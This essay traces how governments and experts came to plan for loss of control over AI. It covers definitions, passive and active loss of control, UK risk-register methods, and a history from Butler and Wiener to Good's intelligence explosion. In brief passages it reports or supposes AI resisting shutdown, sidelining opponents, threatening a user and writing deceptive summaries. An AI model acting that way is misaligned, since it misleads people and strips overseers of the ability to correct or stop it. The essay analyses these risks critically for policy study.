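# How governments and expert bodies came to plan for loss of control over AI

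## What loss of control means and how governments plan for a risk

Loss of control is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to operate beyond anyone's ability to direct, correct or stop them. Founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised it in the middle of the twentieth century, but governments long gave it little attention. In 2016 a White House committee concluded that worries about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outdoes people at every mental task, should barely affect current policy. Over the next decade, some officials began to handle the risk with the tools they use for floods and pandemics. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to make that principle central to Britain's presidency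 of the G20 group of large economies.

### What the term covers

Discussions of loss of control often start from the definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which one or several AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Control here means the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it.

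Both halves of the definition exclude something. A criminal who steals an AI system and steers it towards fraud is still someone, so the theft is misuse and the system remains under control, though in the wrong hands. A system that misbehaves for an afternoon until engineers switch it off fails the second half. (Lawmakers have since written rival definitions, some of them wider.)

The damage from a loss of control could vary widely. Some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction, but the first edition of the same assessment, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) finds that some researchers count loss of control as a harm in itself, while more treat it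 as a dangerous state that may or may not lead to harm.

A more basic objection is that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, whether people can still get what they want, such as a dependable food supply, matters more than whether they command an AI system. AI could disrupt that supply without any system escaping human command. Control in this sense is a matter of degree, and even quite modest AI can reduce it. The point is fair, and it explains why control matters. For emergency planning, though, the narrower sense is probably more useful, because the wider one includes many problems that governments already handle under other names.

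### The systems and their overseers

The systems in question are general-purpose, meaning they can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess. The familiar examples are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write, translate or program. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, whose answers do nothing until a person acts on them, an agent can create files, take actions on the web and hand parts of the job to other agents. An agent's access to other systems therefore matters as much as its intelligence. Bengio and colleagues contrast a customer service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing, which might be able to set up new computing resources for itself.

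Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and to step in. Each is of little use without the other, because people have to notice a problem before they can decide to stop the system, and then need a way to stop it. Engineers would call this a control loop, which has three steps: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety-critical industries to look for failures at each step of such a loop, including delays between steps.

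The strictest arrangement is a "human in the loop", in which a person approves each action before the system takes it, but this becomes slow and expensive when a system takes thousands of actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also studies a cheaper arrangement. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes how it works. AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour and people audit what the monitors flag, so people see only what the monitors catch.

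### Passive and active loss of control

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising real oversight. According to the House of Lords Library, this may happen because AI decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, because people trust automated decisions too much (automation bias), or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

In a clinic where software marks suspected tumours and a doctor approves the result, the doctor might examine every image at first. After some months of good results, approval may become a formality, and the doctor may get worse at spotting tumours. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence for both effects. In one study, clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected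 fewer of the AI's mistakes when correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

A single clinic can retrain its doctors, so this is only a small-scale example of the mechanism. It would become loss of control if hospitals, banks and ministries depended on AI so heavily that nobody could take back the decision-making. The evidence does not cover dependence on that scale, and Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects "highly speculative".

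In active loss of control, AI systems act to undermine oversight. The standard illustration is a capable machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off, no coffee arrives, so the machine has a reason to make the switch hard to reach. The *International AI Safety Report* quotes one researcher as saying, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." The machine would have this reason even without fear of death or ill will, because staying in operation is an instrumental goal, one that is useful for achieving almost any other goal. The example shows only that the incentive exists, and experiments are needed to find out whether real systems would act on it.

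Official documents do not always cover both forms. Bengio and colleagues devote their 2026 chapter on loss of control to the active form and discuss over-reliance mostly under human autonomy. Readers who take "loss of control" to mean only a rebellious machine will miss the other form, and much disagreement comes from people having different forms in mind.

### Misalignment is a separate problem

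An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. One cause is a flawed measure of success. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which people short of time rated an AI system's summaries. The system learned to write summaries that were increasingly false but convincing, some with invented quotations that the raters believed. Another cause is that a system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always leaving the coin in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

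The researchers kept control of the coin-collecting agent because they could stop the game, change the training and try again. Developers also kept control in a more alarming case from Bengio and colleagues' report, in which an early version of a leading chatbot produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin a user. The message was a case of misalignment because no one had intended it, but the chatbot could not stop its developers from altering or withdrawing it.

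Someone might also deliberately build a system to resist interference, out of malice or because they believe people should not restrict AI. If it then escaped everyone's control, including its maker's, it would still be doing what its maker intended. Passive loss of control can happen without any fault in the software. Barrett and colleagues stress that an organisation may become dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as it was trained to.

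Misalignment nonetheless makes active loss of control more likely, because it gives a system an unintended motive to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues write that the system must also be capable enough to defeat oversight, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so.

### Five steps in planning for a risk

Procedures differ between states, but handling a serious risk involves five basic steps. Officials name the risk, define it, judge its likelihood and impact, make someone responsible for it, and write and rehearse a response. Britain is a convenient example because it publishes much of its method. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July 2026, is the public version of its internal National Security Risk Assessment and has 95 entries.

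According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials drew up the list of risks for the 2023 register by consulting specialists in government, universities and industry. Risks are also added in response to events. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) links a new entry on "digital resilience failure" to the global IT outage of July 2024, and one on cyber attacks against water infrastructure to reported attacks on that sector. If a risk has never produced an event, the case for including it has to rest on argument alone.

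Officials then turn the name into a scenario precise enough to plan for. British planners call this the "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, it is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. A hospital needs this kind of detail to work out how much fuel to store. Loss of control must be defined just as carefully, because officials using a loose definition would raise the alarm whenever a chatbot was rude, while a very strict definition might apply only after it was too late to act.

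The third step places the scenario on two scales.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood is the chance that the scenario occurs within five years, or within two for malicious threats such as cyber attacks, which change faster. Each boundary on the likelihood scale is five times the one below it, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five usually moves a risk by only one row. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels of outside experts then challenge the scores. Active loss of control doesn't fit neatly into either time frame, because it starts like an accident but then resembles an attack.

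Each risk also needs an owner, because otherwise nobody has the job of estimating it. In Britain, the owner is a department or other government body, which must assess the risk. For AI, responsibility varies by country. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI safety institute has a mandate that includes loss of control, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

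The last step is the response. The Cabinet Office explains that the register includes the capabilities responders would need if the scenario happened. The legal framework is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, on which the UK government (2026) has invited views ahead of a review. Much of the planning deals with consequences that many emergencies share. For example, a hospital without power needs generators whether a storm or an AI system cut the supply. Stockpiles and generators do not help to stop the AI system, however, so that needs a separate plan, and a rehearsal to check whether the people named in it have the access and authority to carry it out.

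### Acute risks, chronic risks and events without precedent

British planners distinguish between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a long-running problem that wears down security, the economy or a way of life, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance. The UK government cites the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk. Chronic risks can raise both the likelihood and the impact of acute ones, according to the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

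Officials place acute risks on the matrix of likelihood and impact but assess chronic ones by a separate method. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials should describe a chronic scenario as a rise or fall in the risk over a set period. This is sensible for a slow trend but gives an emergency team no particular event to prepare for.

Passive loss of control looks like a chronic risk, while a sudden escape from oversight would be an acute one. Barrett and colleagues also describe an "accumulative" version, in which weaknesses build up for years until some event triggers a loss of control, so a chronic risk may become acute.

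The hardest part of assessing a risk with no past cases is judging its likelihood. If planners had only the historical record, and the chance of an event were the same in every five-year period, a long run of periods without one would let statisticians say with 95% confidence only that the chance per period was below about three divided by the number of periods. To justify the lowest row of the table, they would need some 1,500 uneventful periods, or 7,500 years. General-purpose chatbots reached a mass public only in late 2022, so the absence of an event since then is compatible with almost any row. The chance is also hardly constant, because the systems keep changing.

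Planners score some events that lack an exact precedent. The 2026 register gives "Disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. Only the pathogen would be new, and earlier pandemics give some idea of how often new ones occur and what they do. A nuclear exchange by miscalculation has never happened either, but it is also on the matrix, and analysts can reason from decades of near misses and military doctrine.

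Experts have to estimate the likelihood of loss of control from what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They disagree about all of these, and the disagreements compound. An expert who puts the chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% are three rows apart on the likelihood scale, and there is no series of past cases to show which is closer. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait for proof.

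## Fiction and the first computer scientists, 1863–1964

The argument over whether machines could take control began some eighty years before the first electronic computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a provincial newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the editor signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman then farming sheep in the mountains inland. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machine evolution, Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony and had already published an anonymous dialogue about it in the same paper.

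### Butler: control passes without a battle

Butler wrote about machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, and far quicker to develop than animals or plants. People do for machines what natural selection does for animals, because they keep and improve the ones that serve them. His example was the pocket watch, a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for them what intellect had done for humans. (He may have been thinking of the governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed without anyone touching it.)

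In Butler's version of the takeover, the machines gain power without a fight. Each day more people tend machines for a living and more devote their careers to improving them, until the machines hold "the real supremacy over the world". The machines would have no reason to attack, since they would still need people to feed, repair and build them. Butler expected them to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, and suggested that humans might be better off that way. His letter nonetheless ends with a call to destroy every machine immediately. He added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved their servitude had begun.

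This last step would also imply that wheat governs people, since they cannot give up farming either, and few would accept that conclusion. Dependence becomes loss of control only when people also hand over decisions, and the machines of 1863 made hardly any.

Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*. In it, a traveller finds a country whose people had been persuaded by a scholarly book to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The book's author feared the speed at which machines were turning into something else, not any machine that already existed. He also argued that people should not feel safe just because machines cannot reproduce without them, since red clover reproduces even though it needs bees to do so.

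The novel also gives a reason why nobody stops developing machines. Anyone who neglects them or uses inferior ones loses out to competitors who don't, so each person benefits from speeding up a development that may be bad for everyone. A rival Erewhonian writer objects that machines are merely extra limbs, as a spade is a longer forearm, but he loses the argument.

It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. In the preface to the second edition, he denied laughing at Darwin and hinted that the chapters parodied some other book's "specious misuse of analogy". The analogy is shaky, since a steam engine has no offspring that inherit its traits. Gruetzemacher (2026) also points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the machines in *Erewhon* never take control. The takeover is a forecast in a book within the book. But the argument about dependence and competition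 works without the biological analogy. It describes passive loss of control in nearly its modern form, including the competitive pressure that the House of Lords Library lists among the causes.

### Čapek's revolt and Asimov's rules

The Czech writer Karel Čapek put the violent version on stage in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. A company on an island manufactures artificial workers from a substitute for living matter. They are so cheap that people stop working and eventually stop having children, and governments buy robots as soldiers. Then a scientist at the factory secretly makes some of the robots more like humans. The altered robots lead an uprising that kills everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They learn too late that the formula for making more robots was burned.

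*R.U.R.* anticipates active loss of control, but Čapek's robots rebel because they have come to resent and despise their masters. The modern argument does not need this motive, since the coffee-fetching machine of the previous section has a reason to resist shutdown without any feelings. Čapek was perhaps more perceptive about what comes before the revolt, when people give the robots both the work and the weapons, a passive loss of control that makes the active kind possible.

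Later readers often conflated Butler's story with Čapek's. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey from Ithaca College, traces the theme of machines that become conscious and turn on their makers to Butler. Butler's Erewhonian author did discuss machine consciousness at length, but the revolt is much more Čapek's.

The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of murderous robots and gave his own robots built-in rules. In "Runaround" (1942) he set out three laws, in order of priority. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule. And it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. (The European Parliament would later cite both Čapek and Asimov in a resolution on robotics.)

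The story is about how the laws go wrong. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. The engineer who gives the order doesn't mention that it is urgent, so the robot's pull to obey is weak. Its pull towards self-protection is unusually strong, because the robot was expensive and its builders wanted to protect it. There is an unforeseen danger near the selenium, and at a certain distance from it the two pulls cancel out. The robot circles there indefinitely. One engineer breaks the deadlock by walking into mortal danger, which triggers the first law.

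"Runaround" is a story of misalignment by the definition used here, because nobody permanently loses control. Each rule is sensible and each adjustment had a reason, but together they produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Asimov chose cases in which his rules would break, so the stories can't show how often real rules would. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), vast computers run the world economy and have stretched the first law to cover humanity as a whole. They quietly sideline people who oppose them, and one character concludes that humanity has lost any say in its own future, though she isn't sure that this is bad. The ending is very close to the kindly domestication Butler described, but the computers' manoeuvres against their opponents belong to the active form of loss of control.

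### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in the 1930s, discussed the idea outside fiction. He gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing argued against the common view that you cannot make a machine think for you. He described a machine that would learn from experience under a teacher, rather as a child does, and then asked what would follow if people built such machines.

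Turing argued that machines would probably soon outstrip human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

Turing gave reasons for expecting machines to become more intelligent than people, but his "therefore" also depends on the more intelligent party ending up in charge. He gave no reason to expect that, and human politics does not reliably work that way. He did not say whether people would surrender control or lose a struggle for it, though his reference to Butler suggests surrender. In another BBC talk that year, he considered turning off the power at strategic moments and said that even if this worked, humans would feel greatly humbled. His wartime colleague I. J. Good offered a fuller argument in 1965.

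The talk had little influence at first, and its text appeared in print only after Turing's death. But in January 2026, the House of Lords Library cited it to show peers that concern about loss of control dates from the early days of computer science.

### Wiener's argument in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, addressed much of what Turing had left out. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers of automation to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago, and *Science* published a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with a common claim, much like Turing's, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people had dismissed Butler because they took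 this to mean that humans would always be able to correct a machine, but Wiener thought this whole attitude was wrong.

His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple program of this kind scores each possible move with a formula such as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f measures some feature of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces ahead or their freedom to move, and each w is a weight that says how much the feature matters. It then plays the move with the highest score. If the weights are fixed, the machine plays rigidly, and an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick for ever. A learning program stops from time to time to examine the record of past games, works out which weights would have gone best with winning, and carries on with those. The old trick may then fail.

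Wiener reported that game-playing machines were clearly better at checkers than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He also acknowledged that they were clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy throughout, and that they played chess like a fair amateur.

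Wiener then turned to speed. He allowed that people could probably understand any machine they built eventually, but that this might happen long after the machine had finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly can understand what the car is doing and still hit the wall. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot sense the body's position and so falls over. Similarly, an off switch is no use to people who cannot tell in time that they should press it. In the terms of the previous section, the intervening part of the control loop works but the sensing part fails.

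In the meantime, such a machine would carry out its instructions literally, which Wiener compared to the way magic works in stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener imagined military planners using a learning machine to decide when to launch missiles. They would have to train it on war games because they could not train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it their real purpose and not "a colorful imitation of it".

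In the missile example, the machine has a flawed measure of success, which the House of Lords Library calls goal misspecification. But Wiener's fear depends on all the conditions holding together, because people can stop a slow machine with a badly stated purpose, and a fast machine with the right purpose does no harm. His example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output fails for this reason. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, but six months is ample time to notice the unsold bottles, so the owner's problem is inattention. The missile example is much better because a launch takes minutes and nobody can reverse it.

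Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Masters want slaves to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This comparison is the weakest part of the article, because Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program had wishes of its own before anyone gave it an order, as a Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome did.

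Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper clipping about Wiener with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". The headline nearly reverses his argument, in which a machine can do harm without malice.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was the best-known of the programmers who had lost to a checkers machine, and he disagreed with Wiener completely. His reply appeared in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives an extract. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, must either believe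 in magic or regard the human will as an illusion too.

As a claim about causes, this is correct for both a checkers program and a large language model, since each does what its code, training and inputs make it do. The claim is also useful for assigning responsibility, because it rules out the excuse that the computer did it.

But Wiener's argument was about whether the makers can foresee and correct what comes out, and there Samuel's own program is evidence against Samuel. In a 1959 paper he had reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. He had supplied the rules, the aim of winning and a list of features that might matter, but not the right weights for those features, which he did not know. The program had to find the weights, and it could beat him only because it found something he had not put in, at least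 not in a form that would have let him predict its moves.

Turing had made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. That ignorance is far greater now. Samuel wrote the list of features, so he could tell which feature each weight applied to. Developers of large language models choose a training method and the data, and training then sets billions of numbers that have no such labels. Wiener's concession that people will understand any machine sooner or later may be too optimistic for these systems.

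Samuel also conceded more than he seems to have noticed in his remark about subsidiary intentions. The coffee-fetching machine's instrumental goal of staying in operation would be a subsidiary intention, and nobody would have to program it in separately.

Samuel's argument was stronger for the machines of 1960. The checkers program could only choose moves on a board, and he could switch it off at any time. He could lose a game to it without losing control of it, so Wiener's talk of escape was exaggerated. Wiener later told the story with a different ending, in which the machine regularly beat its inventor until the inventor learned a little more about checkers.

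Wiener's point about speed also needs qualifying for systems that learn, because people choose how fast a machine may act and whether a human must approve its irreversible steps. The danger is real where they have given up that choice, usually to save money or keep pace with a rival, which returns to Butler's argument. Wiener's point about purposes has only become stronger, because a programmer can't state the aim "be a helpful assistant" as exactly as "win at checkers". An AI system that learns its aim from examples may also learn the wrong one, as the coin-collecting agent in the previous section did.

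Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), commenting on a gentler paper that Wiener had written in 1952, said the later Wiener had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified". The record up to 1981 supports him, as computers had done a great deal of good and none had escaped human control. His reasoning is less convincing. Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought machines were far simpler than brains, so the only danger in them was the human stupidity built into them. Samuel granted that the gap in complexity had narrowed a good deal and that computers would soon do many jobs Wiener had thought beyond them, but he still kept Wiener's comforting conclusion.

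### Laziness and the fruit of knowledge

By 1964 the question had reached the general press. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) traced the fear back through science-fiction androids and Frankenstein's monster to the sorcerer's apprentice. That February, an interviewer asked Wiener in *U.S. News & World Report*'s *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand. He said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

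Wiener still warned about war games, but much of the interview concerns people who would rather not decide. He called them gadget worshippers and summed up their attitude as leaving it all to "Tin Mike". If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He estimated that people used computers intelligently in only 10% of cases, because many buyers hoped to purchase intelligence they lacked. He made the same complaint in his book *God and Golem, Inc.*, also from 1964. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he wrote that the future would be a harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock in which we can lie down".

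Within four years, the scientist best known for warning about machines that surpass their makers had made passive loss of control his main concern. Samuel's objection does not apply to this kind of loss, because a machine that does exactly what people put into it can still end up making their decisions if they let it.

Wiener did not think anyone could undo the invention of computers. He compared it to eating from the tree of knowledge, since even people who chose not to use computers would know they were available. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at the same institute, told the magazine that trying to stop computers would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that it was more sensible to build dams and control the flow. Wiener thought restraint was possible in particular cases. People had held back advances before, he said, and a country that makes a new weapon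 does not have to use it immediately. For nuclear weapons, he wanted machines that would calculate the consequences of pressing the button in many circumstances and, above all, show when not to press it.

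## The argument that self-improving machines would outrun control, 1965–2008

Wiener's learning machines improved their own play, but people still designed them. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime colleague of Turing, considered what would happen once machines designed machines too. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes a 1959 report in which Good expected an "explosion" as soon as a machine was good enough to design a better one. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

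Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to a human baby would multiply the cost, but getting from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting bigger. But a machine that rewrites itself could also end up with different aims, and mathematicians later tried to prove when its aims would stay the same.

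### Good's argument, step by step

The famous version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By "ultraintelligent" he meant able to far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
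2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than people can.
4. The best machine that people can design is the ultraintelligent machine itself, so it could design something better than itself.
5. The same goes for each successor, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

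Good did not state step 4, but his argument needs something like it, and it is fairly plausible. The gap is in step 5, because each machine can be better than the last without ability ever rising very far. If successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, the scores keep rising but never reach 2. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if the improvements do not shrink too quickly.

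People who quote the passage often leave out the condition in step 6. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), for example, ends the quotation just before it, which makes Good sound more confident than he was. The condition is also odd, because a machine that is not docile might give false advice about how to control it, and people would need some other way to check the advice. Perhaps Good meant that a docile first machine could help people control its less predictable successors, in which case docility would have to survive every redesign.

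By 1970 Good was warning that switching off the power might not be simple. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine recommends its own operators, suggests paying them well, and picks older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they do that of politicians. The operators lose the ability to turn the machine off by following advice that sounds reasonable, so the passive loss of control comes first, as in Čapek's play.

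### From rising ability to lost control

Steps 1 to 5 are about ability and do not mention control. The owners of an engineering firm may employ people who are far better engineers than they are, and still run the firm. To conclude that people would lose control of self-improving machines, the argument needs at least three more premises:

- People have less time to check each version than they had for the one before.
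- They understand each version less.
- Any correction has to work before the next version exists.

If a thorough inspection takes three months, inspectors can keep up with new versions that arrive once a year, but they fall behind as the interval shrinks to a month and then to a day. This applies Wiener's point about speed to design. But inspectors fall behind only if someone starts the next version before they have finished, and people can decide to wait.

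Good gave a reason to expect human understanding to fall. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People can still check some things they could never have produced. For example, a simple program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, however the proof was found. No comparable procedure exists for verifying that a system has the aims its developers intended, so the premise is stronger for aims than for mathematics.

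The premise about correction assumes that a system with a faulty aim may pass the fault on to the next version it designs. That version would be more capable, and so better at hiding or defending the fault. Developers can still correct it late by going back to an older copy they have kept, unless the newer system can stop them.

People could lose control of machines without an explosion in the strict sense. Butler's machines took over slowly, and even a slow rise in ability could outpace slower regulators. Someone could also accept Good's explosion and still expect to keep control by pausing for inspection. The three premises explain only why a faulty system might get past its overseers. The argument for why it would have a reason to try came in 2008.

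### A model of the feedback

A simple equation shows what is at stake in step 5:

dI/dt = k·I^r

Here I is the system's ability, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the general pace, and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If r is 0, a smarter system improves no faster than a stupid one. If r is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed of progress. Starting from I = 1, with k = 1 per year, ability grows like this:

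| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

For r = 0.5 the formula is I = (1 + t/2)², for r = 1 it is I = e^t, and for r = 1.5 it is I = 1/(1 − t/2)², where t is time in years. The last formula's denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches 2.

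The dividing line is r = 1 because doubling times lengthen below it and shorten above it. With r = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 10 months, the second 14 and the third 20. With r = 1, every doubling takes a little over 8 months. With r = 1.5, the first three take about 7, 5 and 3.5 months, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. All three systems keep improving for ever, so Good's argument up to step 4 is compatible with any of them, but "explosion" fits only the system with r = 1.5 and perhaps the one with r = 1.

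Sandberg describes economists who rejected values above 1 because nothing real becomes infinite. He replies that the standard theories of gravity also produce infinities, which mark where the theory stops applying. A model can be accurate until shortly before it breaks down, but it can also break down much earlier. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model of world population, which fitted past data with this kind of explosive curve and implied an infinite population by 2026. Actual population diverged from the curve around 1970.

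Early modellers of AI tended to get explosive growth because they assumed strong feedback. Sandberg reports that in a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, machines join the community of computer scientists and shorten the time that computing power takes to double. The model reaches infinity less than five years after near-human AI arrives, and cutting spending to a hundredth delays this only to between 21 and 22 years. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, which is stronger feedback than any fixed r. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about technology, told Moravec that he found an exponent above 1 hard to justify in theory.

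In the long run, r matters more than anything else in the equation, but k can matter just as much over the few years an emergency planner has to consider. With r = 0.5 and k = 10, ability rises to 121 in two years. With r = 1.5 and k = 0.01, the explosion is 200 years away. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but doesn't show that overseers could keep up.

Intelligence, I, also has no agreed unit. If it grew in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, Thorstad notes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people believe. He prefers measures such as chess ratings, which have risen only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. But every 400 points of chess rating multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The same history can therefore support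 different values of r, depending on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The best reason to expect a low r is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. Smarter researchers would still have only the harder ideas left to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they had to spend vastly more to do it because research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

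The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which in the simple model means an r of at least 1. His evidence was that the difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing much. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The objection seems right, but Thorstad is disputing the prospect of a machine that exceeds people by many orders of magnitude. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An advance of that size might be enough to defeat oversight.

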